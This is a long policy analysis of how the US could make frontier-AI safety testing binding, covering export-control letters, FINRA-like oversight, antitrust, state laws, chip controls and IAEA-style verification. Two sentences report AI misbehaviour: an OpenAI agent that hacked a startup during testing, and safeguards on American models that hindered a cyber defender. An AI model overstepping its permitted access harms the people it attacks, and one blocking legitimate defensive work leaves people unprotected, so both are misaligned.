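*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump's June order published in the Federal Register, creates a voluntary procedure for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building passes the classified hacking benchmark and so counts as a "covered frontier model". If the model qualifies, the developer can give agencies access to it for up to 30 days and then help them choose the "trusted partners" who get access next.

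The 30 days come before the release to those partners, not before the public launch, so the public may wait longer than 30 days, as the law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at cyberattacks would not qualify.

The order gives nobody the power to approve or block a model. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing AI models. According to The Next Web, an earlier draft would have required a 90-day review and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. Trump cancelled that draft's signing on 21 May because he worried it would weaken America's lead.

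The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the directive against Fable 5 was the preclearance regime that the order had disclaimed. That fairly describes the directive's effect, but the order did not forbid it. Section 3(c) limits only what agencies can do under that section. Section 5 preserves their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

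The order also does not protect a developer that cooperates, because it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A person close to Anthropic said the company had tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval to deploy, the Miami Herald reported. If so, the approval had no legal force, and the government reversed it three days after launch.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short. The order also provides no new money, so agencies have to do the work with their existing budgets.

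### How an export rule stopped sales at home

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually does this by publishing a rule. It can also send a single company a private "is-informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

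An export rule can apply inside the United States. If a company in California reveals controlled technology to a visiting French engineer, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to France. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Americans could legally have kept using both, but Anthropic had only 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), and switched the models off for everyone.

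A lab that checked its customers' nationality could have kept selling to Americans. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect this information, according to HSF Kramer. If other labs do the same, they would still lose their foreign customers under a future export order, but the order would no longer stop a launch in the US.

#### Whether using a model is an export

The letter's legal basis is also doubtful. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, Lutnick relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these provisions to restrict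 all foreigners worldwide.

A more basic problem is that someone who uses a model over the internet receives only its answers, while the weights, architecture and source code stay on the company's servers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as releasing the technology. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, adds that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend export controls to remote use. The House would have had little reason to do that if BIS already had the power.

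The Commerce Department could reply that access to a model can leak the technology through distillation, in which a competitor asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay questions this argument because the deemed-export rule exempts compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, sets out a better argument for the government. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. But this would justify controls only on such answers. To ban all foreign access, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop them, and the two sides disagreed about that.

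There are also constitutional objections. In the 1990s the EFF, a digital rights group, challenged export controls on encryption software and helped establish that the First Amendment protects computer code as speech. The group now makes a similar argument about access to AI models. Sanctions law would not avoid the problem. According to the Harvard essay, the law covers some cloud services but bars the president from controlling "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

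Courts may not settle these legal questions soon. Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary law on challenging agencies, so a company has to argue that the department exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the department had exceeded that authority. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic had chosen to negotiate instead of suing.

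#### What the tool is good for

Export controls are least useful when a developer posts a model's weights for anyone to download, which is the hardest kind of release to undo, because the rules exempt software that its maker has published widely. The controls also do not cover a model that a foreign company offers to Americans from abroad, because that is an import.

They do give officials a lot of influence over American labs that sell access to their models. Lutnick's letter of 26 June lifted the licence requirement for a list of named organisations, according to Tech Policy Press, so the government in effect chose Anthropic's customers. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the original letter and had not needed to. When a member asked how the government could make the next lab come forward, Kessler said companies now knew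 BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026).

That threat makes the review much less voluntary, but labs can't tell which test results would lead to a letter. In June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick to state his legal authority and provide the technical evaluations and the criteria for restoring access, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). As a partial remedy, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish a general control with technical thresholds, so that developers would know before launching a model which abilities worry the government.

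### Making a promise binding

A membership contract is the quickest way to make a voluntary test mandatory. Labs that joined SAFA could agree to submit every frontier model, wait for the result, and pay a fixed sum if they released a model early. American courts will not enforce a payment that is merely a punishment, so the sum would have to be a reasonable estimate of the harm from the breach, which is hard to produce for an AI model. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads customers about its safety tests, but it cannot make the company promise to run any.

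The government could go further as a customer by refusing to buy any model that had not passed an approved test. It would probably not need a new statute, as long as the requirement was related to what it was buying. A lab whose model failed could still sell it to other customers.

So far the Trump administration has used its buying power mostly to get fewer restrictions on models. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February and March 2026 Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's evidence "slim". Judge Rita Lin ruled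 in late August that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI, and Fortune (2026) expected the government to fight the ruling. The government can still set conditions on what it buys, but the decision makes it riskier to use purchasing as a general punishment for a lab that displeases it.

An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot impose new duties on private companies without authority from the Constitution or a statute. The Supreme Court established this in 1952, when it stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act to require labs to report their safety tests. This 1950 law lets the government collect information about industries important to national defence, but using it to block a product would be much harder to justify.

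A general requirement that models pass a test before release would therefore need an act of Congress. The act would have to define the covered models, name an agency, set penalties, and provide a right of appeal. It would also have to define "release". Otherwise, a lab could offer a model that failed the test to several hundred customers it calls partners and say the model had not been released.

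| Instrument | Who has to comply | Power over a release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership contract | Labs that sign | A court can enforce the agreed terms | Labs can refuse to join |
| Purchasing condition | Companies that want federal business | None over other sales | Applies only to what the government buys |
| Export-control letter | The company that receives it | Stops foreign use, and all use if the company cannot identify foreigners | Doubtful authority over remote access |
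| Executive order alone | Federal agencies | None | Needs a statute behind it |
| Statute | Every developer it covers | Whatever Congress grants | Congress has to pass it |

### Why FINRA's powers are lawful

FINRA's power over brokers comes from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, as later amended, which also gives the SEC final authority over FINRA's rules and penalties. Without this oversight, FINRA's powers would probably be unconstitutional.

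Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help to regulate its industry, but a government agency must have the final say. In 1936, in Carter v. Carter Coal, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and their miners set wages and hours for the whole industry. In 1940, in Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins, the court upheld a replacement law under which private boards proposed coal prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them.

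#### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

FINRA's dispute with Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, was about when the SEC must review an expulsion. A FINRA panel had ordered Alpine's expulsion and told it to stop certain practices. While Alpine was appealing, FINRA accused it of ignoring the order to stop and began a fast-track case to expel it immediately. The SEC could have reversed the expulsion later, but by then Alpine would probably have gone out of business.

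In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that Alpine was likely to win its private nondelegation claim. FINRA could go ahead with the hearing, but it could not expel the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the deadline for requesting a review had passed. The ruling was preliminary and did not affect FINRA's inspections, fines or rule-writing.

It still complicates Hassabis's plan. In the compulsory stage, a failed test would immediately keep a model off the American market. If a private body made that decision and a federal agency reviewed it only months later, the lab could use Alpine's argument. A large lab would have a weaker case than Alpine did, because it could keep selling its older models, but a startup with only one model might not survive the wait for review.

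Congress could avoid the problem by having the private body run the tests and recommend a result, then giving the agency perhaps ten days to decide. The agency would need enough experts of its own to disagree with the recommendation, because otherwise the labs' organisation would in effect be making the decision.

The agency would also need power over the content of the tests. In 2020 Congress created a private regulator for horse racing and put it under the FTC, which could reject the regulator's rules if they conflicted with the statute but could not rewrite them. A federal appeals court struck down the arrangement for that reason in November 2022, and within six weeks Congress gave the FTC power to change the rules. If an AI body chose new benchmarks every quarter, its supervisor would need similar power and would have to be able to use it within the quarter.

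The Supreme Court has accepted a large private role in a federal program. In FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025), it upheld a telephone subsidy fund even though a private company calculates the figures behind the charges, because the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision. While SAFA remains voluntary, it exercises no government power, so the limits on giving such power to private bodies do not apply to it.

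### An agreement to slow down

Hassabis also wants the Standards Body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs, which would raise antitrust issues. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally rule an agreement to limit output illegal without considering whether it had benefits. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed among themselves not to train larger models for six months, prosecutors could treat the pause as an agreement to limit output. Companies can face fines of $100 million or more, executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

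Concern for safety would be a poor defence in an antitrust case. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), a professional association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception. The argument that an AI race is too dangerous to continue is very similar to the engineers' argument.

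Shared safety tests carry less legal risk. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a product standard against any harm to competition, but they expect a fair procedure. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code. In Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to this conduct even though the code was about safety. Gomez's accusation that the large labs are forming a cartel would be much more serious if the labs chose SAFA's thresholds to catch a competitor's model without a good safety reason.

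#### The exemption

The government could avoid the antitrust problem by ordering each lab to slow down, because a company that obeys a legal order isn't making an agreement with its competitors. Such orders would require a statute. The labs could lobby for one together, since courts generally protect joint appeals to the government.

Congress could instead exempt an agreement among the labs from antitrust law. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors to help national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. The government used this section during the COVID-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. That agreement was meant to get more goods to people who needed them,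 so using the section to hold back production would be a considerable departure.

The Justice Department could also tell the labs in writing that it did not intend to prosecute. This would be quick, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue. A new exemption would be safer for everyone if it covered only limits on training, internal use and release, kept the ban on discussing prices, customers or salaries, and required officials to attend the meetings.

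#### When to start and when to stop

Hassabis's "if deemed necessary" is too vague a trigger for a law that suspends competition. Congress could borrow the more precise trigger in Anthropic's safety policy, which is a doubling of the pace of progress, plausibly caused by AI. But METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration fell above and below that threshold, depending on the method. Such a threshold would turn every decision into an argument about statistics, and the lab would hold most of the best evidence.

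It would be easier to prove that a trigger based on a specific danger had been met. For example, the law could apply when testers found that a model gave novices substantial help in making a pathogen and that its safeguards had failed under a serious attack. The disadvantage is that the dangerous model would already exist, though blocking its release and the training of a stronger one could still prevent harm.

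The law would also have to specify what must slow down. Inspectors could check compliance with limits on training runs fairly easily, because the largest runs need enormous data centres. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A limit on compute alone might therefore leave labs free to keep improving their algorithms, using their own models for much of the research.

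Deciding when a slowdown should end is harder still, because the law could not tie the end to any measure of understanding. A fixed term, such as 90 days, would at least prevent a slowdown from continuing by default, and the agency would have to publish new evidence to renew it. The drawback would grow with each renewal, because developers outside the slowdown could keep catching up. If only the leading labs paused for 90 days and everyone else kept up their pace, open models would close about 40% to 75% of the four-to-seven-month gap in cyber skills that AISI estimates.

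### The administration's position

The Trump administration has wanted more influence over frontier models since the spring of 2026, but has mostly avoided asking Congress for new powers. In early July it was negotiating with AI companies over voluntary standards that would set benchmarks and timelines for releases and clarify who could use new models at home and abroad, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026).

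Some officials wanted to go further. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes a draft order, circulating within the administration that summer, to create a self-regulatory organisation of companies that make state-of-the-art models. It had stalled by August. Even if Trump had signed it, the order alone could not have given the organisation FINRA's powers. Trump could have told agencies to work with the organisation or to favour its members when buying AI, but only Congress could have made membership compulsory. Courts also generally do not let an agency hand its decisions to outsiders without permission from Congress.

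*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page accord six companies signed at the White House on 29 September calls for four layers of checks, including outside reviews and independent supervision at board level. Trump accurately called the accord "morally binding", since it gives nobody a clear right to sue. Its signatories disagreed about what came next. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", whereas Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text mentions future "laws or regulations" without specifying them.

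On 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (2026). A task force can get agencies to work together, and Clayton's position may give it better access to intelligence about foreign models. But a president cannot create new legal powers by setting up a task force, so this one would have to rely on powers that agencies already have, such as export controls.

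Early in November, Trump said of AI, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). On 19 November, however, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). Voluntary audits and an occasional export-control letter are consistent with both statements, but a compulsory test that could keep an American model off the market would be hard to reconcile with the later one.

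### State laws

The binding American rules written specifically for frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. A lab's published framework is therefore more enforceable in California than the commitments it made by signing the White House accord.

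New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. For a large lab, the deadline matters more than the fine, because officials would learn about events like the Medicare breach in days instead of months.

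Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and adds a stronger check by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. This is the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of these duties requires developers to get a state's permission before a launch, but they could supply much of the evidence a federal regulator would need to decide when to intervene.

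### Congress and pre-emption

Developers would rather follow one national law than several state ones. Congress can give them that through pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, but the president cannot do it alone. Trump's December 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft a federal replacement. The state laws remain in force unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

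In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a House bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the override would apply to state laws on AI development, which probably includes all three frontier laws. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, the override could delay the Illinois audits until 2030.

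Members of Congress have also proposed ways to stop a model that is already running. After an OpenAI agent hacked a technology startup during testing in July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Like an export order, a shutdown power would do little to stop a model people had already downloaded.

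The proposal closest to a watchdog with real authority comes from the Senate. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

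This resembles Amodei's agency more than Hassabis's Standards Body, since the government would make the decision. But the report relied on unnamed Senate aides and people close to the talks, and the senators had not published any text by mid-September. They had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts, while Cruz said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats, which suggests a narrower law.

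The Senate draft would also override state laws, which would give the labs a reason to accept a federal power to block their models. But the override is much easier to write than the blocking power, and the labs want it more. If Congress passed only the override, the United States would have fewer binding rules on frontier AI than it has now.

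## How a US-led body could bind other countries

Even if Congress passed every law Hassabis's plan needs, those laws could not compel a company in Beijing or Paris to submit its models. To influence such a company, a US-led body would have to control something the company or its government wants. The United States has a large market, the best AI chips and the most capable models, and could withhold access to any of them. It could also join other countries in refusing to trade with countries that do not regulate AI properly.

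### The call for a US-led coalition

The case for American leadership rests on where the industry is. American labs make the strongest public models, and American companies design most of the chips that train them. A US regulator could therefore oversee most frontier AI development without other countries' help. Hassabis writes that America's "economic and technical standing" puts it in a good position to take the first step.

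The lab leaders made a similar case to the heads of the G7 governments at a closed-door lunch in Évian-les-Bains, France, on 17 June 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports, citing CNBC's unnamed sources, that Amodei and Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules. Amodei wanted its members to cooperate on access to frontier models and to exclude China from their trade in chips and critical components. Altman asked for his international forum. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, agreed that the United States could lead, but the lunch ended without binding commitments.

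According to Semafor, Carney compared Altman's forum to the Financial Stability Board, which Carney used to chair. The board coordinates financial regulators and reviews whether countries follow its standards, but cannot force them to. Lehane of OpenAI hoped that common standards would help other countries secure "continued access to the frontier models".

Access was contentious because five days earlier the Commerce Department had barred all foreigners from using Anthropic's best models. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset", and that the United States was starting to use AI as a weapon against its allies. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) describes talks led by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, on getting the models to Europe through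 trusted partners. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter".

PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) likens the proposed coalition to a "NATO for AI". NATO's treaty commits the United States to help defend its allies, but nobody at Évian announced a comparable American commitment to keep supplying those allies with AI models. Hassabis's essay, published a month later, does not call for excluding China.

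### Refusing access to the American market

If Congress made Hassabis's test compulsory, a foreign lab would have to submit its model and wait, or give up its American customers. Until a frontier model was tested, cloud companies in the United States could not legally host it and businesses there could not buy access to it. Most commercial labs would probably submit, just as foreign drug makers apply to the FDA. Kahn points out that many countries' drug regulators rely heavily on the FDA's decisions, so a strict American test could become the world's standard without a treaty. Hassabis also told Axios that being designated a frontier lab would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset", which might attract labs that expected to pass.

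The Commerce Department can already block technology from companies that a foreign adversary controls, under rules that grew out of a 2019 executive order. In 2024 it used those rules to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans. It could try to ban a Chinese model the same way, but it would have to find a security risk in the model itself, and a missed test might not be enough. The rules would not help against a lab in an allied country.

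A government that builds a model for its own army does not need American customers, as Kahn notes, so restricting its access to the US market would not affect it. Such a restriction would also have little effect on a company that used its best model only internally or gave it away.

### Withholding chips

Chips give the United States some influence over labs that do not care about its market. The time needed to train a model is roughly

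t = C / (N · s · u)

where C is the number of operations in the training run, N the number of chips, s the peak speed of each chip, and u the share of that speed achieved in practice. With fewer or slower chips, the same run takes longer.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. It estimates that Horinger has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7% of Colossus 2's. Epoch AI's directory entry *Colossus 2*, updated on 27 November, lists the American site at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which would put Horinger at 5.5% of Colossus 2's computing power.

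An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision. If the chips reach 40% of their peak speed, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would take Horinger almost a year and Colossus 2 about 20 days. But a run of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in Anthropic's proposed rules, would take Horinger less than four days. The chip shortage slows China's largest projects, but Chinese labs can still train models that a watchdog would want to test.

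China will find it hard to close the gap with its own chips. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei's total output of computing power is about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Memory is the main constraint, and smuggling it in would not solve the problem. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei illegally imported ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as Chinese firms will supply to it in 2028, it would produce only about a ninth as much computing power as Nvidia.

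#### Renting chips abroad

Chinese labs have made up some of the difference by renting American chips in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that this was legal because BIS did not count renting computing power as an export. A data centre in Malaysia could rent chips to a company that was not allowed to buy them.

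A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there.

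The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it works with at a time. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, added up across linked data centres. That many chips would take more than a year to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations. If companies obey the rule, Chinese labs will no longer be able to train frontier models on rented American chips without a licence.

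This could significantly affect Chinese labs. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access entirely. Other countries also have few alternatives to American chips. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad.

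#### A lever or a blockade

The Commerce Department's rule on AI chip sales abroad will undermine Chinese labs' ability to train advanced models on American chips, according to its text as quoted in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). It does not offer the labs chips in return for submitting their models. If the United States withholds the chips whatever a lab does, the lab gains nothing by cooperating with a watchdog.

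To bargain with China over testing, the US would have to be willing to sell it some chips. The Council on Foreign Relations argues against loosening the controls on Nvidia's H200, because three million of them would give China more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. A limited sale might still be worthwhile if it secured early access to Chinese models, but the US would be giving up some of its lead for a promise that might be hard to check. Offering chips in exchange for testing is better suited to countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, which want American chips for their own data centres. The US could make testing a condition of the export licence.

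### Withholding frontier models

The June directive showed that the US can cut off foreign access to its models within hours. The threat of a cutoff works mainly on friendly countries, because OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse to serve customers in China. Cutting off access also weakens the threat by encouraging other countries to depend less on American technology. European countries and Canada were already trying to do this before June, according to PYMNTS, and the directive gave them another reason to hurry.

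The November rule also formally abolished an export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. A future order to withhold weights would therefore need another legal basis, perhaps a private letter like the one to Anthropic. A coalition would be more attractive if its members had a published right to the models as long as they followed the rules. Members would also need to receive notice and be able to appeal before the US could withdraw that right.

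### Certifying whole countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed a way for countries to use trade to enforce common rules. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and check whether each country had adopted and could enforce them. It would certify countries, while national regulators would remain responsible for companies.

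Participating countries would pass laws against importing goods that rely on AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export advanced chips and models to those countries. A government that wanted its AI companies to sell abroad would have a strong reason to regulate them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) develops a similar idea around computing power. Under that proposal, an international agency would monitor national rules, and data centres would report how customers use their chips.

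Other industries already work this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits each country's oversight of aviation but has no power to ground planes. The FAA assesses for itself whether foreign regulators meet the international standards, and it can bar a country's airlines from the US if the regulator falls short. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. It has no founding treaty, yet most of the world has adopted its standards because banks are wary of doing business with listed countries. The task force is probably the best precedent for a small group of rich countries setting rules that others follow.

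Enforcement usually fails because punishing a rule-breaker burdens the government that does it, so each would prefer to leave it to the others. Trager and colleagues would make enforcement a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading with an uncertified one could lose its own certificate. This would make the system stronger but harder to start. If a few large markets left, others might follow until little remained of the agreement.

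For frontier AI, the paper suggests separate national licences for training runs above 10²⁴ operations, companies that use a lot of computing power, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not rent chips to unlicensed developers. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but the country would still have to impose any penalties itself.

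The import ban is the hardest part to enforce. Customs officers can check a ship's registration, but they cannot tell from a piece of software which AI model helped write it. Governments could reasonably ban products that run on an uncertified country's model. But a ban on everything such a model helped design would be almost impossible to enforce, and would invite retaliation from China, whose supply chains the G7 countries depend on.

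### Kimi K3 without a test

Moonshot, a Chinese lab, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Kahn writes that it almost equalled the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic, much sooner than many people had expected. This lag is shorter than AISI's estimate of four to seven months for cyber skills, though that estimate came from different models and a narrower set of tests.

If Hassabis's test had been compulsory and Moonshot had published K3's weights without submitting the model, the Standards Body could still have downloaded it and begun testing that day, with better access than most American labs give outsiders. The results could have helped banks, hospitals and software companies prepare. But defenders would have had no head start, because testing would have begun only when everyone else got the model.

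The US could then have used its market power by ordering American cloud companies to stop serving K3, ordering American websites to remove the weights, and banning Moonshot from selling access to its own servers. Businesses that worry about legal risk would mostly have complied, but criminals would not have, and anyone could still have downloaded the weights from a Chinese website. A ban could also have hurt some defenders against cyberattacks. Kahn links to a Fortune story about Hugging Face, which turned to a Chinese model during an autonomous cyberattack because the safeguards on American models hindered its defence.

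Chip controls would have affected K3's successor, which might have arrived months later. They could not have recalled K3 or stopped people from running it, because running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did.

Withholding American models might have made K3 less capable if Moonshot had trained it on their answers, a practice called distillation. Many people suspected Moonshot of this at the time, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US would investigate whether Chinese companies were taking American technology. It is doubtful that distillation explains most of K3's ability, because by 21 July the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about three weeks in total, and GPT-5.6 for less than two. Moonshot could still have used their answers in the last stage of training, and it may have had access to earlier models for much longer.

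Of these levers, only certification could have led to a test before release. If China had wanted to keep its certificate, its own regulator would have had to stop Moonshot from publishing K3 until the model passed. If China had stayed out, the other members could have kept K3 out of the products they bought, but they could not have stopped people from running it on their own computers. So the result depends on whether the Chinese government values trade with the members more than the freedom to release models as it likes.

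China might also have its own reasons to agree. Trager and colleagues note that all the great powers share an interest in keeping small groups from threatening them with open models. Hassabis expects that open models could have dangerous biological and nuclear abilities by early 2028, which would endanger China as much as the US.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

An agreement with China would need verification, since neither government would trust the other to comply. Altman and others point to the IAEA as a model. Its inspectors check whether countries are diverting nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons.

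Each country reports how much material it has, where it is, and every transfer. Inspectors visit, count the containers, weigh some of them, and measure radiation or take samples to check the contents. They then calculate the "material unaccounted for":

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a storage site begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 40 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure 519.4 kg, 0.6 kg is unaccounted for. That is well below 8 kg, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb, and may just be measurement error. But at a plant that processes 8,000 kg a year, a 1% error amounts to 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and tamper-evident seals to show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

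Accounting works only for material that inspectors know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them, partly at a site they had been visiting. The IAEA then developed an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and test dust for traces of uranium or plutonium. Most countries have since accepted it. If the IAEA finds a violation, its board can report the country to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response.

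### What inspectors could count for AI

SiliconANGLE argues that AI is much harder to inspect than nuclear plants because outsiders can see little of the training that labs do inside data centres. The buildings themselves, though, are easy to see. For the Horinger estimate, Cottier and Bye bought satellite images and counted the cooling units, then worked out how much heat the units could remove and so how much power the chips could draw. Coloured "ghosts" around some of the fans in the images showed that they were turning. One group of buildings had too little cooling for powerful AI chips.

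The estimate did not require Huawei's cooperation, but it is rough. The 90% confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers also had to infer the type of chip from sales data, and satellite images cannot show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

An inspector would need much greater accuracy to detect cheating. At the 40% efficiency assumed above, a run of 10²⁵ operations in 100 days would take about 2,900 H100s or about 3,850 of Huawei's 910C chips. Huawei had sold about 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so a secret project could use less than half a percent of them. The 3,850 chips would draw about 6 megawatts, judging by Horinger's power use in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, and a large factory can use as much.

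A register of chips would be more precise. Trager and colleagues suggest giving each advanced chip a unique ID and recording who owns it. Inspectors could then apply the IAEA's equation to chips, with less measurement error because each chip is a single object. They could also check what a random sample of chips was being used for. If 1% of the chips at a site were being used for forbidden work, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

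| What inspectors would check | Method | Readiness in December 2026 | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images of buildings and cooling | In use, with wide margins of error | Small or disguised sites |
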